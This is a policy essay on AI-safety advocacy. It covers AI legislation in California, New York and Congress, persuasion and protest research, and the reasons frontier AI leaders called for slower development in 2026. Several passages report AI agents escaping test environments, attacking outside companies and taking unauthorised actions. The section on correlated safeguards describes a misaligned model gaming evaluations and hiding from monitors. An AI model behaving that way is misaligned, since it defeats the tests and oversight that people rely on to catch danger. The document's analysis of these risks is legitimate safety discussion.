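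New York legislators made concessions to get a law signed, but these did not satisfy its opponents. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the limit on releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future still spent millions opposing Alex Bores, who helped write the law, in his congressional primary.

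Some opponents object to any state regulation of AI. Congress spent much of 2025 debating whether to prohibit states from regulating it, according to The Independent. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year prohibition from a budget bill. A broad prohibition could have overridden a modest transparency law as easily as a strict liability law, so a state legislator would have gained little protection by asking for less. Small requests can fail in national legislatures too. Britain's government rejected both an AI kill switch and a ban on superintelligence.

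Companies can keep lobbying against a broad law after it passes. The European Union's AI Act takes effect in stages, which gives them time to lobby before each deadline. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

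That proposal left in place the main safety duties for makers of the most capable general models. These duties, which began in August 2025, consist largely of assessing risks, documenting the work and reporting serious incidents, much like those in SB 53. This somewhat supports asking for small steps, since the lighter duties held up better. But those duties also apply to only a few companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe.

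### Whether the failed bill prepared the later ones

In his veto message, Newsom did not reject Wiener's goal. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature on another approach. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he later signed SB 53 and then, in September 2026, another law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks.

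The September order also brought back parts of SB 1047: Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch and outside evaluation of models, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The agencies published an 85-page report in November. Four lawmakers have since drafted bills based on its recommendations, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. State senator Jerry McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations. Another senator, Josh Becker, has proposed a bill on pacing AI development, which goes further than SB 1047. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants "real shutdown authority" in law.

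Two years after the veto, California is reconsidering much of what Newsom turned down. The failed bill helped, because it led him to appoint the experts and left officials with provisions they could reuse. But Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm over AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped from testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies. Without those incidents, California might not be reconsidering the kill switch.

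SB 53 also gave California a law to extend. Newsom asked for independent checks on the safety plans that it already requires, and for companies to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of an AI system. The state evidently stayed interested in the subject after passing a modest law, though in a calmer year legislators might have been content to leave the law as it was.

### Deciding what to outlaw

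Senator Bernie Sanders has asked for much more. In March 2026 he drafted the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

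*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to hold developers to their word. It notes that OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Meta that it would "stop development", if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely. These voluntary commitments gave supporters of a ban a useful argument, even though critics call such commitments empty.

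The bill's definitions could make it much broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would use the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that only matched people. A second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

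The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one of six "precursor" traits, and its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as deliberate violations. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research. By the sponsors' account, the bill would therefore outlaw AI that companies already use.

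Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would look at the bill's text. The bill's breadth matters politically because people who rely on today's models have more to lose than people who are only denied a future product. The sponsors could avoid some opposition by letting people keep using existing models and banning the training of more powerful ones.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Two months later, however, the group joined the lawsuit asking a judge to stop five companies from developing new models.

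The bill has little chance while Trump is president. The day before the sponsors unveiled it, he told the United Nations that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins". Lawmakers have also had trouble uniting behind less sweeping rules, according to Fortune. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the House proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers in July 2026. But *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided even within their own parties.

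In November, after the midterms, Casar suggested a narrower request. He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, could be a priority for the new Congress and might even win some Republican votes.

### Retreating to a smaller request

Casar's retreat resembles a technique that psychologists call the door in the face, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it on students at Arizona State University. The researchers asked some students to spend two hours taking young offenders to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They asked others to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After these students refused, the researchers asked them to go on the zoo trip instead, and 50% agreed.

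A third group heard about the counselling job but did not have to refuse it before being asked about the zoo. Only 25% of them agreed, so the contrast between a big favour and a small one explains little of the effect. Cialdini thought the effect arose because people feel obliged to answer a concession with one of their own.

A second experiment supports him. When the same person made both requests, 56% of students agreed to the smaller one, compared with 32% of those who heard only the smaller request. When a different person made the smaller request, 11% agreed. Each group in these experiments had only about 20 students, but Oliver Genschow and colleagues replicated the main effect in a larger study published in 2021.

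Unlike these students, legislators often hear the smaller request from someone other than the person who made the larger one. Wiener wrote both of California's bills, but Sanders and Casar did not write the House bill on audits, so this research gives no reason to think that their ban would help it pass. The effect also weakens when time passes between the two requests, and Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto.

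Another limit is that people may not do what they agreed to do. In 2012 Thomas Feeley and colleagues combined the results of 35 years of experiments and found that the technique made people more likely to say yes, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they then kept their promise. This work might help an advocate who wants a lawmaker's signature, but it is a poor guide to whether the lawmaker will vote for a law that donors, party leaders and companies oppose.

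Other experiments support starting small. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny road-safety sign two weeks before. ControlAI hopes for a similar effect when it first asks lawmakers to support a statement and later asks them for harder public actions.

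Advocates can ask for a ban and then settle for less, or ask for a small step and then for more. Both techniques work best on people who don't notice them, and professional lobbyists will notice. Companies that know an advocate wants a complete halt may resist even a small law, because they expect another request after it. Advocates who ask for a ban they don't want also risk losing the trust of lawmakers who take them seriously.

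### Five safeguards that may fail together

Advocates who agree on tactics may still disagree about whether many small protections can add up to a large one. Suppose a government requires five safeguards: tests before release, monitoring of AI agents, outside audits, incident reports and liability for harm. Each has a 20% chance of failing to prevent a particular catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is:

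0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

A sixth safeguard of the same quality would reduce this to less than 0.01%. On these assumptions, an advocate should be happy to add one imperfect rule each year.

But if a single cause defeats all five, the chance could be as high as 20%. A capable misaligned model might recognise tests and behave well during them, which would also mislead the auditors. It might hide its actions from monitors, leaving the company with no incident to report. And the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make a company fix a problem it doesn't know about.

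A smaller common cause is still enough to dominate the result. Imagine a 5% chance that the model can defeat every safeguard, with independent failures the rest of the time. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 20%, each must fail about 16% of the time when the model can't defeat them all. The total chance of catastrophe is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16⁵ ≈ 5%

This chance is more than 150 times what it would be with fully independent safeguards, and adding a sixth safeguard that the model could also defeat would barely lower it. The government would need to prevent the company from training such a model, or find a safeguard that the model couldn't defeat.

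Segerie suspects that this technical question explains much of the disagreement between people who work with governments and those who campaign for a halt. He accepts that one capable system might defeat many technical measures in the same way. But he thinks rules are more independent, because a weak audit, a badly chosen threshold for release and an unenforceable liability law fail for different reasons. The rules still depend partly on technical measures to catch dangerous behaviour, so they aren't completely independent.

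He also argues that a safeguard can be useful even if it would not stop a superintelligence, because it might catch a weaker system misbehaving and create the political will for stronger rules. California in 2026 is an encouraging example. But this argument depends on a visible failure happening before an irreversible one, and a model that hid its intentions well might not fail visibly first.

The same reasoning applies to a ban, which would depend on chip tracking, inspections and penalties that could all fail together if the United States or China left the agreement. The figures above are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely safeguards are to fail together. An advocate who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can reasonably spend years adding safeguards, while one who thinks it is one in five will want to stop the training.

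### Losing the ability to stop

Small steps also take time, during which a ban may become harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt.

The halt he has in mind would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would also let rival countries check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

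Barnett rates how hard each of the 15 developments would be to undo:

| Difficulty of undoing it | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spreading to places governments can't track; society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | The political influence of AI companies; countries refusing inspections |

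Three of the four reversible developments are political. Advocates who lose a vote can try again after the next election, but governments can't undo a discovery that researchers everywhere already know about.

A dangerous model would be hard to contain once a company had trained it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few, so governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no known method could prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

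More efficient training would also weaken a limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the slowest rate, and only one at the fastest. The estimates vary too widely to show how long governments have, and either rate could change.

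This makes gradual reform riskier. California took about 19 months to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53, and the second bill required less than the first. If legislators strengthened such laws every few years, they might not be ready to impose a ban until it could no longer be enforced. Barnett thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so he recommends acting early.

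The weakness of this argument is that it includes no date. An advocate could have used it to demand action five years ago and could use it again five years from now. But Barnett recommends measures that would make a later halt possible, rather than using the argument to call for an immediate one. He says these measures would impose relatively little burden today.

Most of the proposed measures are small steps. Governments would require new AI chips to report their location and would keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. They would pay for research on how to tell whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, incidents and their stocks of chips, and employees who speak up would be protected. American and Chinese officials would begin to share information.

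Some of these measures would meet more resistance than Barnett's estimate of their cost suggests. He wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing power from large data centres instead. Chip companies might lose customers, and foreign governments that want their own AI industries would probably object.

Still, advocates can use his list to choose between small steps. SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower protections would help governments decide when to impose a halt, while age checks on chatbots would not. Larger requests don't necessarily help more. Sanders's moratorium on American data centres might slow the growth of computing power, but it could also push new chips into countries that are harder to inspect.

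Casar's narrower bill is more promising, because AI that automates AI research is one of the developments Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Such AI would also make controls on human researchers much less effective. But the bill will be difficult to draft. According to Reason, the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, and developers already use AI for a growing share of their research. Casar would have to specify how much of that research AI may do before a company breaks the law.

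## Whether confrontational groups help or harm moderate ones

A group that blockades an AI company's offices also affects other advocates. The blockade could make people who only want safety tests look reasonable by comparison, or it could lead lawmakers to treat everyone who worries about AI as a crank. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, which is a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more extreme ones.

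The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, after studying donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). As parts of the movement became more militant, white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP instead of turning against the whole cause. But civil rights also dominated the news in those years, which might have made donors more generous anyway. Who counts as radical depends on the audience. In Social Change Lab's summary of Haines's work, the radicals include Martin Luther King's organisation.

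### Radical tactics and radical aims

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than donation records can. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a campaign group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. In the animal rights experiment, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or took more extreme action, blocking offices, throwing blood and entrails over delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

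The table shows average support for the moderate group, on a 7-point scale for animal rights and a 100-point scale for climate.

| Experiment | Aims of the other group | Support if the other group was peaceful | Support if it used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights | Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate | Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate | Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

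Overall, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 points in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more about 54% of the time. The radical group lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the moderate group's gain.

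In these experiments, radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. This counts against some advocates' hope that demanding a ban, such as the one Bernie Sanders has proposed, will make audits look modest. Such a demand might still have that effect on legislators, who compare bills more carefully than the public compares campaign groups, but the experiments provide no evidence that it would.

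Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which probably sharpened the contrast. Simpson and his co-authors think that people who hear about the groups weeks apart might be more likely to lump them together. Even in experiments, a radical group doesn't always raise support for moderates. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that it did in one experiment with 485 people, but in another, with 455, it only lowered support for the radicals.

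### Blocking the M25

A protest by Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, let researchers look for the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022 the group's members spent a week climbing onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop the traffic. Social Change Lab, which knew about the plan in advance, used the polling company YouGov to survey a representative sample of British adults just before and just after the blockade, and 1,415 people answered both times.

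*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reported that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, had risen from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

The blockade probably didn't cause the whole rise. According to Social Change Lab's own report, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness could therefore account for about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or only about a third. The UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest.

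COP27 could also explain the link, if people who followed the climate news that fortnight heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that support for climate policies should then also have risen faster among people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil. Support rose across the whole sample, but no faster among those people, and perhaps slightly slower. There were also weak signs that support fell among people who already disliked environmental groups and rose among sympathisers.

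### Attention at the price of support

Two of the three researchers behind the 2022 experiments had earlier found that disruptive protest can damage a cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with a total of 3,399 participants according to the psychology site Psyciencia. People who read about activists blocking highways or vandalising property supported the movement less than people who read about milder protests. In five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less sympathy for the activists, and stopped identifying with them.

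Extreme protests lost support even among people on the activists' side. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion campaigners who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam. Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, all but seven of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they thought it would win public support.

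These findings are compatible with a positive radical flank effect, because one person can dislike Just Stop Oil, think better of Friends of the Earth, and be no keener on climate policy than before. But the evidence on whether confrontation harms the cause is mixed. Simpson and his colleagues found no such harm in 2022. Neither did two studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), although disruption did turn people against the activists. The more recent *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that support fell for both the movement and climate policies.

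All of these studies measured attitudes. Simpson and his colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition or attend an event, but didn't check whether anyone did. A change of a few points in a charity's popularity may have no effect on a minister's decisions.

There is much less evidence about effects on policy. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) combined surveys with an analysis of press coverage. They concluded that the group had drawn attention to new oil and gas licences and forced politicians to talk about them, without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies. Its effect on support for the wider climate movement was less clear. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto not to license new oil and gas fields, but a party already committed to clean energy might have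 made that promise without the protests.

Transformer describes a similar case. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked it. The group itself said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes.

The protests that drew this sort of attention also led to long prison sentences. In 2024 a judge jailed five people for organising the M25 blockade, four for four years and one for five, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Several countries have also passed stricter protest laws in response to climate activism, and those laws restrict peaceful groups too.

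### A movement with few well-known groups

No published experiments seem to have tested how protests about AI affect support for moderate AI safety groups. Social Change Lab's 2026 trial compared messages about different harms, not different kinds of protest. A useful experiment would have some people read about a blockade of OpenAI's offices and others about a peaceful march, then ask them a week or two later what they thought of an organisation that tests AI models. It would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the 2022 experiments.

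Until someone does this, advocates have to rely on evidence from the climate movement, which is much better known. About 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the M25 blockade, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. Social Change Lab suspects that the positive effect works best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI, Stop AI or METR. Someone who first hears of AI safety through a news report about a blockade knows of no moderate group to compare the protesters with.

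Social Change Lab still favours a mass movement. In a 2025 report, it complained that most advocacy on AI had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements are well suited to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because they can press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from having groups with very different tactics because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. Screenwriters on strike, opponents of data centres and people who fear superintelligence share no such goal. Rogers suggests that they meet regularly to look for one.

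The commentator Anton Leicht expects a negative flank effect. He fears that a popular movement would squander the credibility of AI safety's experts, and has written that a popular strategy exposes sensible organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects simplistic slogans to dominate such a movement and leave it with unworkable proposals.

The surveys give some reason to doubt the first of these fears, at least for public opinion in the short run. But Leicht is mainly concerned with policymakers, and nobody has measured whether a blockade makes officials less willing to meet a different group. An official might cancel a meeting after a single embarrassing headline. Leicht's worry about bad proposals is separate, because a movement could make its moderate members more popular and still propose a bad law.

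Companies may react differently from officials. In David Baron's model, described earlier, a threat from a confrontational group makes companies keener to work with a cooperative one. If that is right, the same protest could reduce a moderate group's access to ministries and increase its access to frontier developers.

### Threats and violence

OpenAI went into lockdown in November 2025 after a threat, allegedly from a member of Stop AI. The threat created the kind of association Leicht had warned about two months earlier. Stop AI said it had expelled the member and alerted the police. Rogers told Transformer that violence could bring a whole movement down because the movement "suddenly feels tarnished".

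More serious incidents followed in 2026. In April, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). Officers had found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. The man pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, a judge scheduled the next stage of the case and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

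Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the police made no arrest. The same month, someone who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft.

Not all of this should be blamed on warnings about extinction. The last threat seems to have come from a personal grievance. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that people can also become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will upend their lives, as its promoters often say. But the man accused of the attack on Altman's house had written about extinction and reportedly posted in PauseAI's public forum, so the press could easily link the attack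 to groups that warn about extinction.

The survey experiments can't settle how much such attacks harm moderate groups. In the 2022 climate experiment, the moderate group gained support even though the radical activists had thrown stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees. But the stories were invented, nobody in them was hurt, and no politicians or newspapers blamed the moderates afterwards.

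Evidence from real elections, however, suggests that violent protest can set a cause back. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. Peaceful protests tended to raise the Democratic vote nearby. He estimated that violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9% in the 1968 election, as public concern shifted from civil rights to crime and disorder.

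Violence, like lawsuits, could also make company leaders less candid about the dangers of AI. Ellis and colleagues report that technology executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products in public.

### Taking sides by party

Many advocates worry that a louder movement will turn AI safety into a cause for one political party, as happened to climate change in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid this "at all costs". His group tries to appeal to both parties. It welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

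The history of climate politics suggests that other forces do more than radical protest to divide the public along party lines. In 1997 about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 42% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said so. That gap had opened a decade before Extinction Rebellion started blocking roads in 2018. Between the two polls, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned against climate rules, and prominent politicians took opposite sides. Voters who don't follow an issue closely often adopt their party's position on it.

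Disruptive protest may widen an existing left-right divide in attitudes to moderate activists. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. They examined how attitudes to Fridays for Future, which organises authorised marches, changed when the press paid more attention to Last Generation, which blocked roads. In the short term, news articles and comments from readers of left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while comments from readers of right-leaning outlets became less favourable. None of these shifts appeared over longer periods.

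The German study is probably the better guide to what happens once partisan media cover protests, because German readers learned about the protests from newspapers with political leanings, while participants in the 2022 experiments read neutral descriptions. However, people who comment on news articles are not typical voters, and the 2022 experiments found no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

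AI had not split the American parties in this way by July 2025, when nearly all senators of both parties voted against blocking state AI laws. If the climate pattern repeats, politicians' choices will matter more than protesters' tactics. A ban backed only by left-wing members of Congress could make AI safety look more partisan than a hunger strike would. Advocates can reduce this risk by finding sponsors in both parties before publicising a bill, as ControlAI did with its cross-party list of supporters in Britain.

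### How moderate groups can keep their distance

How a moderate group responds to radicals can affect whether it benefits from them. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that the presence of radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, but not when they endorsed those actions. A moderate group that stays silent can't assume it will do as well as one that distances itself, especially if opponents are telling people that the moderates and radicals are the same.

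For groups planning their own protests, the evidence favours peaceful and lawful protest, which avoids most of the loss of sympathy in the 2020 experiments. If a group chooses disruption, it should probably target the company it is criticising, not bystanders. When Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no fall in support for climate policies. The lab speculates that this was because the action bothered fewer members of the public than the M25 blockade did. Blocking the doors of an AI company's offices also spares commuters, but it inconveniences employees, and advocates may need their support. Rob Willer, who worked on both sets of American experiments, also suggests that protesters explain on their signs why the cause is urgent enough to justify the disruption.

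Moderate groups can distance themselves from confrontational ones more convincingly if they do so before anything goes wrong. A group can publish a rule against violence and lawbreaking, as PauseAI has, and avoid sharing staff or money with groups that reject the rule. It can also moderate its public forums and report threats to the police. These precautions have limits, as PauseAI's experience shows, because anyone can join an open forum and reporters will find the messages later.

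A moderate AI group that secretly encouraged radicals would risk its reputation with the officials and company staff it depends on, and could share responsibility if someone got hurt. Some moderates may still be tempted to do it so that they look more reasonable by comparison. Simpson and his colleagues suggest that moderates could benefit from calling attention to groups with more radical tactics.

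Moderate groups don't have to soften their demands to look different from confrontational ones, because the contrast in tactics is what helped them in the experiments. PauseAI, for example, can condemn a blockade by Stop AI and still call for a worldwide halt.

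## What led company leaders to endorse a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026 several company leaders agreed that AI development should be slower. The order of events and the leaders' own explanations offer rough evidence of how much advocates influenced them.

### From June to November

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules on frontier AI like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws because, Amodei explained, nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take, and it had been hard to interest most policymakers and companies in anything stronger. He argued that the risks had now clearly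 arrived, and his main example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found security flaws in widely used software.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The letter asked only for the means to slow AI later.

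Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

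Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

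Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November that outlined a law on pacing and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for limits on AI, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

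### Alarming evidence from the models

Company leaders shifted soon after alarming results from their models, and their new precautions addressed what had gone wrong, as one would expect if the models themselves had changed the leaders' minds. Amodei asked for binding rules about two months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Axios reported that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI then added monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and trigger an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system to block attempts to escape from a test.

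In the September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his position. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, the entire internet could be taken over by a group of agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack and just as misaligned.

This reasoning also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. He thinks researchers would have had little to study then, because models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying those models to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

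Supporters of the 2023 letter can fairly reply that, although researchers couldn't test defences against agents that didn't exist, companies could have improved their security, and governments could have trained evaluators and begun negotiating with each other. This work takes years, and much of it was still unfinished in 2026. Amodei's account is also convenient for him, because Anthropic became a leading developer during the years when he says slowing down would have been pointless.

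### Staff who signed alongside their bosses

AI researchers have influence over their employers because they are hard to replace. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites work by Haydn Belfield, who thinks a shared culture has also helped their past campaigns. If staff pressure moved the leaders in 2026, they would probably have resisted at first and then given way.

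The July letter doesn't fit that pattern. Amodei signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. In September the leaders also went further than the letter by calling for development to slow straight away.

Some people in the industry nevertheless credited the letter with the summer's training pauses. One was Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher. The timing is evidence against this in OpenAI's case, because by 30 July, two days after the letter came out, Altman had already said the attack forced the company to pause. Anthropic linked its pause to the incidents involving its models.

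There is stronger evidence that the letter influenced Amodei's first essay, which borrowed the letter's title and linked to it. Around the start of September, Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and that the company would say more in the coming weeks about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks later.

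Anthropic made that promise about a week before Coxon's resignation became news, so Coxon probably didn't prompt the essay, though the resignation may have affected when Amodei published it or how urgent he made it sound. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon but would have much the same effect as one, amid a surge of public and congressional outrage.

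Employees can also influence a company without making demands. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. A chief executive whose researchers hold such views has good reason to act before any of them threatens to leave.

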